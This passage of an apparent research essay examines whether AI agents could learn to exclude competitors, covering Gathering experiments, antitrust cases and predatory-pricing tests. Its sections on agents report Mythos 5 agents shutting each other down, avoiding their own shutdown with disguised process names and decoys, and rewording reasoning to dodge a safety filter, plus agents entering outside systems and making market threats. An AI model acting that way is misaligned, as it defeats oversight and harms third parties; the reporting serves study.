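Agents learned to remove a competitor in an early experiment at DeepMind. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, trained two agents to play Gathering, a game in which they moved around a grid and earned one point for each apple they collected. Each apple grew back after a set time. The agents could also fire a beam, and an agent hit twice left the game for a set time. Hitting the other agent earned no points, so the only benefit was being able to collect apples without competition.

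The agents used a form of Q-learning in which a neural network replaces the table of estimates, and they trained for 40 million steps. Leibo and colleagues measured aggression by how often an agent fired its beam while both agents were in play. Agents became highly aggressive when apples grew back slowly or when a hit removed the other agent for a long time, and were less aggressive when apples were plentiful or removal was brief.

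Agents that gave more weight to future points also fired more often, probably because the extra apples from removing the other agent come only later. Predatory pricing likewise pays only for a patient firm. But when apples grew back faster than one agent could collect them, even patient agents left each other alone.

Agents with larger neural networks were also more aggressive. Leibo and colleagues explain that collecting apples peacefully requires little attention to the other agent, whereas hitting it requires aim. More capable agents may therefore be more likely to learn sabotage, at least where it takes skill. But agents that learned from a larger store of past experience fired less, probably because the extra experience helped them dodge more than it helped them aim.

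*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) still uses Gathering in research on language models that write strategies for such games. But the game is only a loose model of a market, because it has no prices or customers and a removed agent always comes back. The designers also made the beam one of only eight actions, so agents were bound to try it early in training, whereas a business agent would first have to find a way to harm its competitor.

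### Agents that shut each other down by accident

Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 described a similar contest between language-model agents, which it called "multiagent turf wars". Anthropic found the episode through automated monitoring of most of its internal use of Mythos 5, including evaluations, rather than through a designed experiment.

Mythos 5 agents were solving maths problems, and a fault in the set-up sometimes started several of them in the same working folder. They shared files, software tools and a limit on requests to an outside service. Many of the agents shut down the others and tried to avoid being shut down themselves. Some disguised the names of their programs or started decoys, and others wrote background scripts that stopped any duplicate programs.

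Anthropic describes this behaviour as very rare and observed only one instance, although that instance involved many agents. It was rarer than some other misconduct, such as getting round restrictions, which the monitoring found in fewer than one in 10,000 of the model's outputs. These figures are weak evidence of how agents behave when they have to share resources, because most of the monitored work probably didn't require sharing. Anthropic does not give the relevant rate, which is the share of agents starting in the same folder that attacked others.

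The episode shows that agents can disable each other without being told to compete, even when they run the same model. It is less clear whether they saw each other as rivals. A programmer who finds an unknown program using up shared resources might also stop it, assuming it was left over from earlier work. Some agents wrongly thought their programs kept stopping because a safety filter was reacting to certain words in their reasoning, so they decided to use different words.

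The agents also had no market position to gain, and shutting down another agent helped only because it freed resources for the maths problems. Businesses' agents will seldom share a folder, but they may compete for other limited resources, such as delivery slots. Results from Gathering suggest that the risk is greatest when such resources are scarce and one agent can shut another out for a long time.

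### Breaking into systems without a rival in mind

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) reports that, in tests during 2026, agents entered real outside systems while pursuing a task. This shows that agents have some of the skills sabotage would require. Anthropic considered the behaviour reckless because the agents kept pursuing their task even when this could cause harm.

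But the agents were working on security exercises, and Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond those exercises. An agent trying to exclude rivals would target organisations because they competed with it, whereas these agents did not compete with the organisations whose systems they entered and had nothing to gain from weakening them.

A profit goal could give a reckless agent a reason to target a competitor. To test this, researchers could run a simulated market in which a business agent has accidental access to the stock systems of two other companies, one a direct competitor and the other a seller of something unrelated. If the agent interfered with both equally often, it would probably be careless or curious. If it interfered mainly with the competitor, and more often when the competitor's failure would raise its own profit, that would be much stronger evidence of an exclusionary strategy.

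### When sabotage breaks competition law

A company whose software deletes a competitor's price list may break computer-crime law, however small the company is. If the software spreads lies about the competitor's products, the competitor may be able to sue for a tort, a civil wrong such as defamation or interference with a contract. American courts rarely treat such acts as monopolisation as well, because a tort can badly hurt one firm while customers still have plenty of other sellers. Antitrust penalties are also much larger, since a successful plaintiff receives three times its losses.

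A well-known exception is *Conwood Company, L.P. v. United States Tobacco Company* (2002), a decision by the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, about moist snuff, a smokeless tobacco. United States Tobacco had about 77 per cent of the national market and Conwood had 13.5 per cent. Shops sold snuff from racks that also carried advertising. Conwood presented evidence that United States Tobacco's sales representatives had removed Conwood's racks without the shops' permission and thrown them away. In some months Conwood had to replace as many as 20,000 racks, at a cost of up to $100,000. A Conwood representative testified that the bonus of a counterpart at United States Tobacco depended on how many Conwood racks he could get out of the stores.

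United States Tobacco also advised retailers on which brands to stock. According to the evidence, it gave some of them misleading sales figures so that they would drop competitors' products. An autonomous economic agent that recommends products to retailers on behalf of a manufacturer would have the same opportunity.

The jury awarded Conwood $350 million, which the trial court tripled to $1.05 billion. United States Tobacco argued on appeal that the incidents were isolated among the millions of visits its staff had made to shops. The Sixth Circuit accepted that isolated torts are exclusionary only if they have a significant and more than temporary effect on competition. It quoted a legal treatise's view that business torts violate Section 2 only in "rare gross cases". But it upheld the verdict because the evidence showed a widespread campaign directed by senior managers.

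Several features made the case unusual. United States Tobacco did not dispute that it had monopoly power, and it offered no valid business reason for destroying the racks. The racks mattered more than they would for most products, because tobacco companies had few other ways to advertise. As evidence of harm to customers, an economist testified that retail prices rose by seven cents for every 10 per cent increase in the rack space given to United States Tobacco's products.

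Conwood did not have to show that it had been driven out of the market or even shrunk. Its market share reached 11 per cent in its first decade and grew by about 2.5 percentage points in the 1990s. Total snuff sales also rose, and new brands appeared. The jury could still find harm to competition because there was evidence that, without the campaign, prices would have been lower and customers would have had more choice.

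Suppose the larger ink shop's software sends a marketplace one false safety complaint, which takes the smaller shop's cartridges off sale for a weekend. That may be a tort, but it is probably too brief and isolated to be monopolisation. If the software sends such complaints about every competitor for months, and most customers buy ink through that marketplace, the case begins to resemble *Conwood*. False statements to third parties can be enough to support a monopolisation claim. The Sixth Circuit cites a decision that allowed a radio station owner to sue on the claim that lies to advertisers and the government had protected a monopoly.

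Software could make such campaigns less rare. United States Tobacco had more than 600 sales staff visiting shops, while one agent could send thousands of complaints at almost no cost. But a marketplace might reverse the damage within hours. Conwood restored its displays about 95 per cent of the time but still lost sales, because two or three months could pass before a representative returned to a shop.

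The Mythos 5 agents' behaviour would not meet this test, because they were not competing for customers and had no market power. Competition law may be the only law that could stop spiteful bidding, because bidding too much is not normally a tort or a computer crime. To rely on it, the smaller ink shop would have to show that the larger shop's bids were more than an enthusiastic attempt to win advertising, which would be hard without knowing what each slot was worth to the larger shop.

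## Cases in which deployed algorithms excluded competitors

A large online platform can hide competitors by changing a ranking formula, or match their discounts automatically, whereas United States Tobacco needed hundreds of sales representatives to remove a competitor's racks. Authorities in the United States, Europe and South Korea have accused several platforms of using software in this way. Google lost its last appeal in 2024, but most of the other cases are unresolved. In each case, the authority says that people chose the strategy that the software carried out.

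### Amazon's price war with Diapers.com

The case most like that of the two ink shops is Amazon's price war with Diapers.com, an online shop for baby products. Before Amazon bought the shop's owner, Quidsi, in 2010, an Amazon executive named Quidsi as the most serious short-term rival. He wanted Amazon to match Quidsi's prices "no matter what the cost", according to an email quoted in BloombergQuint's *Amazon Emails Show Effort to Weaken Diapers.com Before Buying It*. The journalist Brad Stone wrote in his 2013 book *The Everything Store* that Amazon's software tracked Quidsi's prices, so when Quidsi changed a price, Amazon's soon followed.

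The antitrust subcommittee of the US House Judiciary Committee (2020) investigated Amazon's price war with Diapers.com in its inquiry into digital markets. Its majority staff cited the price war as an example of a dominant platform selling below cost to drive out rivals. They wrote that Amazon had been willing to lose $200 million in a single quarter to put pressure on Diapers.com (quoted by the American Booksellers Association). At a hearing that year, Representative Mary Gay Scanlon said it was $200 million in one month. Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, said he did not recall, according to GeekWire. Both figures are for what Amazon was willing to lose, and its actual losses may have been smaller.

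Amazon also knew that its target, Quidsi, was short of money. Another executive wrote that Quidsi already expected large losses over the next few years and that "this will make it worse", apparently referring to Amazon's plans. Amazon's executives had Quidsi's forecasts and were putting into practice the theory of predation against financially weak rivals.

Amazon bought Quidsi for $545 million during the price war and closed it less than seven years later. Amazon thus both fought its rival and bought it, which McGee had treated as alternatives. A price war can lower the purchase price, because the owners of a shop that is losing money will accept less for it. If Amazon did lose $200 million in the war, it would have recovered that loss through the purchase price alone only if Quidsi would otherwise have cost at least $745 million. Any later increase in nappy prices would have added to the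 gain, and Scanlon accused Amazon of raising them.

These are the conclusions of a congressional investigation, and no court has ruled on whether the price war was illegal. They show that automatic price-matching can serve a predatory campaign, but the software played only a small part. It matched Quidsi's price cuts, and managers decided that it should keep doing so whatever the cost.

### Matching every discount

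The FTC sued Amazon in September 2023, alleging that it illegally maintains its monopoly. Eighteen states and Puerto Rico have joined the suit. The plaintiffs claim, among other things, that Amazon uses automatic price-matching to stop other online shops from competing on price.

The FTC's complaint against Amazon alleges a pricing method that it calls a "game theory approach". As Fordham Law describes the allegation, Amazon avoids being the first to change a price, and its software finds the lowest competitor price and immediately matches it. In a passage quoted by GeekWire, the FTC says the aim is for rivals' discounts to bring them "only lower margins" and no increase in scale.

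In the ink shop example, the smaller shop sells 100 cartridges a month at €14, and each costs it €10, so it earns €400. Suppose that cutting its price to €12 would attract another 150 customers. It would then earn 250 × €2 = €500. But if the larger shop's software matches the €12 price within minutes, those customers have no reason to switch, and the smaller shop earns only €200. After a few attempts, it will probably stop offering discounts. Matching costs the larger shop €2 on each of its 1,000 cartridges for as long as the discount lasts, so it benefits only if the smaller shop gives up quickly.

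In its complaint, part of which HackerNoon has republished, the FTC says that Amazon's rivals "quickly learn" that price cuts do not increase their market share. The FTC also says that Amazon predicted prices would rise as a result, and that Jeff Wilke, a senior executive, believed the algorithm had worked as he envisioned.

One objection to the FTC's claim is that shops are supposed to match competitors' prices, and Amazon's customers pay less when Amazon does this. A commentator published by Analysis Group suggests that automatic discounting may simply be price competition, and may not harm consumers unless it becomes predatory. The claim depends on discounts that competitors would have offered if they had expected to gain customers from them, which are much harder to observe than the discounts Amazon matched.

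In 2024 the court allowed the claim to proceed. According to the law firm BCLP, the judge considered it plausible that using the price-copying algorithm violated Section 2 of the Sherman Act. At that stage a judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true, so the ruling does not establish that Amazon did what the complaint alleges.

Learning software seems more likely to discover this strategy on its own than the other alleged ones. Tran and Yu's small language models learned to match price cuts without help. When a model's opponent matched its price cuts, the model stopped competing on price, as the FTC says Amazon's competitors did. But neither firm in the experiment could leave the market, so the result is evidence that price-matching can soften competition, and only indirect evidence that it can exclude anyone.

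### Sellers who charge less elsewhere

The FTC's case also concerns the independent sellers who use Amazon's marketplace. When several sellers offer the same product, Amazon chooses one offer for the Buy Box, the part of the page with the main purchase buttons. The FTC says that since 2015 Amazon has used a mechanism called SC-FOD to disqualify an offer from the Buy Box if Amazon finds a lower price elsewhere. According to the agency, sellers' contracts also expressly prohibited them from offering lower prices outside Amazon until 2019.

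Suppose a seller's cartridges cost it €10 each. It sells 900 a month on Amazon at €15, of which Amazon takes €2 as a fee, and 100 a month on its own website at €13, so it earns €3 per cartridge either way. Amazon's software then finds the €13 price and removes the seller's offer from the Buy Box.

The seller could lower its Amazon price to €13. It would then earn only €1 on each of those 900 cartridges, and its monthly profit would fall from €3,000 to €1,200 unless the lower price brought in many more sales. If it instead raised its website price to €15, it would still earn €2,700 even if every website customer left. Most sellers in this position would raise the price outside Amazon.

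A rule about sellers could exclude rival marketplaces, which would be a form of foreclosure. A new marketplace might charge a fee of €1 and hope that sellers would pass the saving on to shoppers. But if sellers charge €15 everywhere to protect their sales on Amazon, shoppers have no reason to try the new marketplace.

The FTC and the states say that Amazon's pricing rules cost American consumers more than $11 billion a year (Rhodes, 2026, *Price Fixing*). Amazon says the rules are about customer trust. This explanation is not absurd, since a shopper who pays €15 for a cartridge and then sees it elsewhere for €13 may well feel cheated. But Amazon also has an interest in how much other shops charge, which makes the explanation less convincing.

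Judge John Chun will decide the case without a jury, in a Seattle trial due to begin on 29 March 2027. Both sides answered each other's pretrial requests on 25 November 2026, and replies are due on 23 December. The trial date could still change. Amazon and the FTC have disagreed over whether to keep it, after a California judge called the January start of a separate trial against Amazon unrealistic, according to Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials*.

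### Why Project Nessie is a different kind of case

The best-known algorithm in the FTC's complaint, which Amazon called Project Nessie internally, predicted which of Amazon's price increases other online shops would copy, and has little to do with exclusion. The FTC says that Amazon raised those prices and kept them high when the other shops followed (Fortune, 2023). The agency says Amazon gained more than $1 billion, and Courthouse News gives the period as 2014 to 2019.

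An Amazon spokesperson told Insurance Journal (2023) that the FTC "grossly mischaracterizes" the tool. He said Amazon had used it to stop price-matching from lowering prices to unsustainable levels, and had abandoned it several years earlier.

If the FTC is right, Nessie harmed shoppers but probably helped competitors, who could charge more without losing customers to Amazon. It worked only if competitors stayed in business and raised their prices too, which makes it closer to collusion than to exclusion. The court dealt with it separately from the monopolisation claims, under the FTC Act's ban on unfair methods of competition.

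### Germany's case against limits on sellers' prices

Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, objects to Amazon software that pushes sellers' prices down. Amazon calculates a maximum price for each product on its German marketplace. If a seller charges more, its offer may lose the most prominent position or disappear. Sellers usually cannot work out how Amazon sets these limits, according to *BGH verhandelt über Preiskontrollen bei Amazon* (Schebitz, 2026).

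Amazon competes with the sellers whose prices it caps. PPC Land (2026) reports that more than 200,000 independent sellers account for about 60 per cent of the marketplace's trade, and Amazon's own retail business for the rest. Jones Day (2026) reports that the authority warned the caps could force sellers to charge less than their costs. If another shop sold our seller's cartridge for €11 and Amazon set its cap there, the seller would receive €9 after the fee for a cartridge that cost it €10. Raising the price on its own website would not help, because the other shop set the low price.

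In a preliminary assessment in June 2025, the Bundeskartellamt also warned that matching the lowest outside price across Amazon's whole marketplace could deter other online shops from lowering their prices. This resembles the FTC's claim about price-matching, except that here Amazon would be applying the lower price to other sellers' goods as well as its own.

On 5 February 2026 the authority prohibited the price controls in three situations and ordered Amazon to give up about €59 million in economic benefits. It found an abuse under Article 102, Germany's general rules on dominance and a special German rule for very large digital companies. It relied partly on Amazon's size. PPC Land puts the German marketplace's share of online retail sales at about 60 per cent, while Linklaters cites 70 per cent from a 2022 decision.

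The authority's findings are more than allegations, but they are not final. The Federal Court of Justice will hear the case on 26 January 2027. Much of the detail is also not public. Wolters Kluwer's *A Bee in the Bundeskartellamt’s Bonnet* notes that the authority's press release contained few facts, and Jones Day points out that it did not explain when a price counts as excessive.

### Google's demotion of rival comparison sites

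A company can steer customers through search results as well as prices. Google Shopping compares different shops' prices for a product and competes with independent comparison sites that get many of their visitors from Google's search engine. In June 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own service in search results in 13 European countries.

The Commission found that Google displayed its own comparison results prominently, usually at or near the top of the page and with pictures, while running algorithms that lowered the position of some kinds of website in the ordinary results. Comparison sites were especially vulnerable to these algorithms. One of the algorithms, Panda, targeted sites with little original content. Comparison sites consist largely of product details copied from shops, so a demotion could look like a fair judgement of quality. But Google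 did not apply these algorithms to its own comparison service, which had several of the same characteristics.

The Commission found that even the highest-ranked rival appeared, on average, only on the fourth page of Google's search results. On a computer, the first page received about 95 per cent of all clicks, and the top result on the second page received about 1 per cent. After particular demotions, traffic from Google to some rival sites suddenly fell by 85 per cent in the United Kingdom and by up to 92 per cent in Germany. Traffic to Google's own service had grown 45-fold in the United Kingdom since the practice began there.

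Because those figures could also reflect a preference for Google's service, the Commission looked at how clicks changed when the same result moved position. Moving the first result to third place cut its clicks by about half, which suggests that position affected traffic as well as the site's quality did.

Google argued that it had improved its search results for users. The General Court, the lower of the two EU courts that heard the case, upheld the fine in 2021 but rejected one part of the decision, because the Commission had not shown even potential harm to competition among general search engines. The Court of Justice dismissed Google's final appeal on 10 September 2024. It agreed that Google had abused its dominance by favouring its own products in these circumstances, but did not say that a dominant company may never do so. This is the only case here in which the highest court has confirmed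 that a company unlawfully used ranking software to exclude competitors.

### South Korea's ranking and taxi cases

The Korea Fair Trade Commission (KFTC), the country's competition authority, has brought similar cases against three of the largest Korean platforms. Korean courts have been less receptive to these cases than European courts have been to theirs.

Coupang, an online retailer, sells its own goods alongside those of independent sellers. In 2024 the Korea Fair Trade Commission (KFTC) fined it about 163 billion won for placing at least 64,250 of its own products at the top of its search results, regardless of where its normal ranking would have put them. The KFTC also found that 2,297 employees had written more than 72,000 reviews of Coupang's own-brand products, giving them an average of 4.8 stars. Coupang compared its rankings to how a shop arranges its shelves, and challenged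 the decision in court. The KFTC treated the conduct as deceiving customers, so its decision did not depend on Coupang being dominant.

Naver runs South Korea's leading search engine and a shopping marketplace. In 2020 the Korea Fair Trade Commission fined it about 27 billion won, nearly all of it for changes to its shopping search. The commission found that Naver had lowered the weight given to products from competing marketplaces and reserved space for products from its own. The Seoul High Court upheld the decision in 2022, but the Supreme Court set that judgment aside in October 2025 and sent the case back.

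Some experimental evidence suggests that such rankings matter. In June 2026 the KFTC published an experiment in which 3,072 people shopped on an imitation platform. Putting the platform's own products at the top increased their sales even when they cost 10 per cent more, according to 서울신문's *검색 상단 올렸더니 구매율 급증”…공정위, 플랫폼 자사우대 영향 확인* (2026). Most people chose from the first few results. Some participants read a notice about the ranking, and they were 18.4 percentage points less likely to buy the platform's products, according to 서's *가격 10% 더 비싼데 검색 상단에 노출되니 구매율 '쑥'* (2026). People who read notices may already be more careful shoppers, so the notice itself may have had a smaller effect.

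The third company, Kakao Mobility, operates South Korea's main taxi app. It also has a franchise whose drivers pay it fees and compete with independent drivers for the same passengers. In 2023 the KFTC fined it about 27 billion won for sending passengers to its franchise drivers first. At first, according to the authority, the app's code explicitly assigned passengers to a franchise taxi within a certain distance even if another taxi was closer.

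In 2020 Kakao Mobility changed the rule so that the app favoured drivers who had accepted a high share of earlier requests. This looks neutral, and it can shorten passengers' waits because these drivers are less likely to refuse. But the KFTC found that franchise drivers accepted roughly 70 to 80 per cent of requests, and other drivers about 10 per cent. In its view, Kakao Mobility knew this and chose the measure to produce the same result as before. The Seoul High Court disagreed and cancelled the penalties in May 2025. The KFTC's appeal was still before the Supreme Court in late November 2026, according to 조 (2026), in *과징금 취소돼도 남는 청구서⋯소송 수년, 비용ㆍ낙인은 기업 몫*.

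In a second case against the same company, the KFTC found that Kakao Mobility had asked competing taxi franchises to pay it fees or share their business data, and had blocked drivers from franchises that refused from receiving requests through its app. The fine was eventually about 15 billion won, and the company's challenge is before the Seoul High Court. Prosecutors have also charged the company and some of its executives. At the trial in June 2026, the defence argued that even a monopolist cannot be forced to share the source of its competitive strength, according to 이데일리's *'콜 차단 의혹' 카카오모빌리티 "거래상 지위 남용 조건 충족 안 해* (2026).

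This second case resembles the supply threat that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview made in Vending-Bench Arena. Kakao Mobility allegedly used access to passengers, rather than stock, as leverage and demanded money or data rather than control over prices.

### Exclusion that looks like good service

Each practice in the table has an ordinary explanation. The last column distinguishes final findings, findings that a court could still overturn, and allegations that no court has tested at trial.

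| Practice | Ordinary explanation | Reason for suspicion | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon matches every discount | Its customers pay less | Internal documents said to describe deterring discounts | Allegation, trial due in 2027 |
| Amazon hides offers that are cheaper elsewhere | Shoppers do not feel cheated | Sellers may raise prices elsewhere | Allegation, trial due in 2027 |
| Amazon limits sellers' prices in Germany | Shoppers avoid high prices | Amazon competes with these sellers | Finding, court hearing in 2027 |
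| Google demotes comparison sites | They have little original content | Google exempted its own service | Final finding |
| Coupang ranks its own goods first | Shops choose their own displays | Employees reviewed the goods | Finding, challenged in court |
| Naver changes its shopping search | Search engines often revise their formulas | The changes favoured its own marketplace | Supreme Court sent the case back |
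| Kakao favours drivers who accept requests | Passengers wait less | Franchise drivers had far higher acceptance rates | Finding cancelled, appeal pending |

A comparison site that drops to the fourth page of search results loses the same number of visitors whether or not it deserved the demotion, so the harm to competitors doesn't show which explanation is right. In Google's case, the most useful evidence was that Google exempted its own pages. A company that sincerely wanted to demote unoriginal pages would have had no reason to do that. An outsider could test for such an exemption by applying the same formula to every site and seeing whose position changed.

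That test would not have helped much with Kakao Mobility's second rule, which already applied to every driver. The dispute was over why the company chose acceptance rates, and whether they measured good service or merely identified its franchisees. Software that learns its own ranking formula could easily adopt a similar measure, because it would use whatever information best predicted the result it was rewarded for.

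The cases also leave little doubt that automated exclusion can work on a large scale. Google's algorithms affected searches in 13 countries, and Amazon's German price controls apply to a marketplace with hundreds of thousands of sellers. A company that automates exclusion doesn't need representatives to watch its competitors one by one, as United States Tobacco did.

### People chose the strategy

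None of these authorities claims that software invented the strategy. An Amazon executive ordered that Quidsi's prices be matched at any cost, and the FTC says the later price-matching algorithm followed a design that a senior executive had in mind. Google decided which services its demotions would apply to. The KFTC accuses Kakao Mobility of replacing one rule with another to keep the same result. These cases are therefore evidence of what an agent could achieve if it controlled a platform, but very little evidence of whether it would try.

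The complaints and trials from 2026 follow the same pattern. In August, for example, the FTC (2026) and 22 states sued Amazon over its advertising auctions, but they allege deception rather than exclusion, accusing the company of secretly inflating what advertisers paid. Amazon (2026) denies misleading advertisers and says that the average cost of a click, adjusted for inflation, stayed flat from 2019 to 2024.

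An agent may have found such a strategy in a real market without being detected, because authorities are more likely to notice strategies that people wrote down. Much of the evidence in these cases came from emails and other internal documents in which people discussed their plans. If pricing software had learned that undercutting a weak competitor was profitable, there might be no such documents, and the competitor might blame bad luck.

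Ranking software could also very easily learn to favour a company's own products. Suppose a marketplace earns €4 on each of its own cartridges and €2 in commission on each one that an independent seller sells, and shoppers prefer the independent seller's cartridge. If the software ranks that cartridge first, 100 shoppers buy one each day and the marketplace earns €200. If it ranks the marketplace's own cartridge first, only 60 shoppers buy one each day, but the marketplace earns €240. Software rewarded for profit would soon settle on the second ranking. Unlike a predatory price war, this ranking raises profit immediately, so the software would not need to plan months ahead or identify the independent seller as a competitor. Fewer shoppers would see the seller's offer, even if nobody at the marketplace had decided to exclude it.

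## Would learned strategies meet the legal tests of market power, price and effect?

A judge ruling on a strategy learned by software would first consider the market power of the software's owner, and only then prices, supplies and the likely effect on competition. The predatory agent that researchers trained by reinforcement learning would probably have broken no law in either the United States or the European Union. The ink shop's targeted price cuts are probably illegal in the EU but might be legal in the United States. The supply threat in Vending-Bench Arena would be hard to challenge as exclusion in either place, unless the agent dominated the wholesale market.

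### Market power comes first

In the United States, a firm without a monopoly can still break Section 2 by attempting to get one. In *Spectrum Sports v. McQuillan* (1993), the Supreme Court held that a plaintiff must prove anticompetitive conduct, a specific intent to monopolise and a dangerous probability of success. A lower court had let the jury infer the intent and the probability of success from unfair conduct alone. The Supreme Court rejected this inference and required courts to examine the market and the defendant's power in it.

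A small online shop could therefore sell ink at half its cost to bankrupt a competitor and still not violate Section 2, because the price war could not lead to a monopoly. Customers would pay less during the price war. If one of 20 similar shops then failed, the remaining 19 would compete for its customers, so the shop that had sold at a loss could not charge more than the others.

Article 102 has no equivalent of the American offence of attempted monopolisation, because it applies only to firms that are already dominant. The European Commission treats a firm as either dominant or not at a given time, although market power comes in degrees. If an agent used predatory pricing to raise its owner's market share from 30 to 70 per cent, Article 102 would therefore not cover the first part of its campaign. American law could apply somewhat earlier, although many courts are sceptical of attempt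 claims against firms with less than half of the market.

The larger ink shop serves 1,000 of the 1,100 customers in our example, or 91 per cent. A court would still consider barriers to entry, because this share would be weak evidence of dominance if ten new shops could open next month. The Commission's list of barriers includes a well-known brand, customers' inertia, and data that competitors cannot replicate. The data that the larger shop's software uses to find contested customers could therefore also help to prove that the shop is dominant.

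Market power matters much less when firms make agreements. In the Arena, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reportedly paid competitors to leave markets. Real companies that did this would be dividing a market between them, which Section 1 and its European counterpart, Article 101, prohibit even for small firms.

EU law can also treat several firms as collectively dominant if they coordinate without an explicit agreement. The firms must reach a common understanding, be able to monitor each other, and have a credible way to deter cheating, and outsiders must be unable to undermine the coordination. The Commission expects algorithms to make such coordination easier in some markets, for example by making competitors' behaviour more visible. Claude Opus 4.8 and its ally acted a little like such a group when they threatened a third seller with a price war. But the third seller was able to undercut them, which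 suggests that they were not yet collectively dominant.

### When a low price is too low

The American price test comes from *Brooke Group*, a case between the small cigarette manufacturer Liggett and its larger competitor Brown & Williamson. In 1980 Liggett introduced unbranded cigarettes at about 30 per cent below the price of branded ones. Brown & Williamson launched its own unbranded cigarettes and gave wholesalers large rebates. Liggett claimed that these rebates pushed Brown & Williamson's price below cost for 18 months, to make Liggett raise its own price.

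Brown & Williamson had only about 12 per cent of the cigarette market, so it could recoup its losses only if the other large manufacturers also kept their prices high. The Supreme Court accepted that this was possible in principle but found the evidence too weak. Liggett had sued under a law against price discrimination, but the Court said that Section 2 likewise requires a price below an appropriate measure of cost and a dangerous probability that the predator will recoup its losses.

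The Court did not say which measure of cost to use. Most lower courts use average variable cost (the expenses that rise with each extra sale, such as buying and posting a cartridge) or something close to it. The second condition can defeat a claim even if the defendant openly sold at a loss to ruin the plaintiff. If new sellers can enter easily, for example, the defendant will never be able to charge a monopoly price.

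The main European rule comes from *AKZO* (1991). The Dutch chemical company AKZO and a small British firm, ECS, both sold flour additives. When ECS started selling to AKZO's customers in the plastics industry, AKZO threatened to cut its prices in the flour business. It then offered low prices to ECS's customers while charging its own comparable customers more. The Court of Justice compared such prices with average variable cost and with average total cost, which also includes fixed costs such as rent.

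Suppose the ink shop's €10 covers only variable costs, and rent and salaries add another €2 per cartridge. The table shows how the two systems would treat three prices if the shop had enough market power.

| Price | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| €8, below variable cost | Predatory | Illegal if the shop is also likely to recoup its losses |
| €11, between variable and total cost | Predatory if part of a plan to eliminate or reduce competition | Usually lawful |
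| €13, above total cost | Not predatory | Lawful |

The middle row matters most for products that cost almost nothing to copy, such as apps, because even a price of zero may not be below their variable cost. The Commission can use a broader measure that includes development costs, but an American court that used only variable cost would find almost no price too low.

In the EU, it does not matter whether the firm could recoup its losses. A dominant firm also cannot defend a below-cost price by saying it matched a smaller competitor. Suppose the smaller ink shop sells off its stock at €8 and the larger shop's software matches the price automatically. In the Commission's view, the match would not excuse the larger shop, though a need to clear its own excess and obsolete stock might.

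The Guidelines that set out these rules do not bind the courts, and on some unsettled questions they give only the Commission's opinion. According to White & Case's *European Commission softens its presumption-based approach in its final guidelines*, the draft published in August 2024 relied much more on presumptions of harm. The final version softened several of these but did not return to the more economic approach of the earlier guidance.

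Abbott (2026) complains in *Competing Too Well* that the Commission still has considerable room to decide when vigorous competition becomes unlawful exclusion. This is less of a problem for predatory pricing than for other conduct, because a firm can compare its prices with its own costs. But if a price falls between the two cost measures, its legality depends on whether there was a plan to exclude competitors.

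### Could an equally efficient rival have survived?

A firm can also exclude a competitor without selling anything at a loss. Suppose an office buys 100 cartridges a month. The larger shop charges €14 but offers the office €1 off every cartridge if it buys all 100 there. The smaller shop has stock for only 20.

Buying everything from the larger shop costs the office €1,300. If it buys only 80 there, it loses the rebate and pays €1,120, which leaves €180 for the other 20 cartridges. The smaller shop must therefore charge no more than €9 each, even though the larger shop never charges less than €13. In general,

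highest price the rival can charge = p − r / s

where p is the full price, r is the rebate per cartridge and s is the share of the customer's purchases that the rival can compete for. Here that is 14 − 1 / 0.2 = €9. A rival whose costs were also €10 would lose €1 on every cartridge.

This is an example of the as-efficient competitor test, which asks whether a rival with the dominant firm's own costs could match its offer without loss. The test was central to the dispute over Intel's rebates to computer makers that bought most or all of their processors from it. The Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion in 2009. In 2017 the Court of Justice ruled that the Commission must examine any evidence a dominant firm produces that its rebates could not exclude competitors. The General Court later found errors in how the Commission had applied the test and annulled the fine. The Court of Justice upheld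 that decision in October 2024.

A test based on a dominant firm's own costs is practical because the firm knows these costs but usually not its competitors'. An owner could therefore program the test into a pricing agent as a limit on its prices.

The equally efficient competitor test is not always necessary. The Commission normally uses it for prices, but EU courts have decided many other kinds of case without it. In July 2026, in a case about Google's Android system, the Court of Justice held that it would make no sense to ask about an equally efficient rival. The Commission also notes that even a less efficient competitor can restrain a dominant firm where barriers to entry or network effects make an equally efficient one practically impossible. It considers some payments harmful by their nature, such as paying a customer to delay selling a particular competitor's products, and a language-model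 agent with an email account could easily make such an offer.

### The predator that never sold at a loss

*Algorithmic Predation* (Pieroth, Petersen and Bichler, 2025) gave each firm in its four-period market a unit cost and no fixed costs, so average variable cost and average total cost were the same. No firm could price below that cost, so firm 0, the predator, could not have met the below-cost pricing test in *Brooke Group* or *AKZO*, however many rivals it drove out.

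It would also pass the as-efficient competitor test, because both it and any rival with the same cost of 0.51 could charge 0.55 and still make a small profit on each sale.

Firm 0's market power is less clear. If every firm in our simplified version of the market sets the best price for the current period alone, firm 0 sells 0.245 units and its two rivals sell 0.1 each, so firm 0 has about 55 per cent of sales. That share would be enough to suggest dominance in the EU if it lasted, but it is a little below the level from which American courts typically infer monopoly power.

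The researchers measured a positive predatory incentive, but this does not change the legal result, because the price tests are designed not to count profit that a firm gives up without making a loss.

The verdict could change if firm 0 also had to pay a fixed cost, such as rent, of 0.03 per period. At a price of 0.55 it sells 0.45 units, so the fixed cost adds about 0.067 per unit and brings average total cost to about 0.577. The price is now above average variable cost but below average total cost, and firm 0 loses 0.012 in that period. In the EU, the same learned price would then be predatory if firm 0 were dominant and had a plan to eliminate or reduce competition. In the United States, it would probably still be lawful.

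An older judgment leaves some doubt about whether prices above total cost can be unlawful in Europe. In *Compagnie Maritime Belge* (2000), a group of shipping lines with more than 90 per cent of the traffic on its routes scheduled ships close to a competitor's sailing dates and matched its rates. The Court of Justice found an abuse, although the Commission had not shown that the rates were below cost. But the lines were close to a monopoly and had made clear that they wanted to remove their only competitor. The Commission now states without exception that prices above average total cost cannot be predatory.

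### A price below cost for one customer in eleven

The targeted version of the ink shop's price war is harder to judge, because the answer depends on which sales a court counts. The larger shop sells 1,000 cartridges at €14 and 100 at €8. Its average price is

(1,000 × €14 + 100 × €8) / 1,100 = €13.45

which is well above its unit cost of €10. But on each of the 100 contested sales it loses €2.

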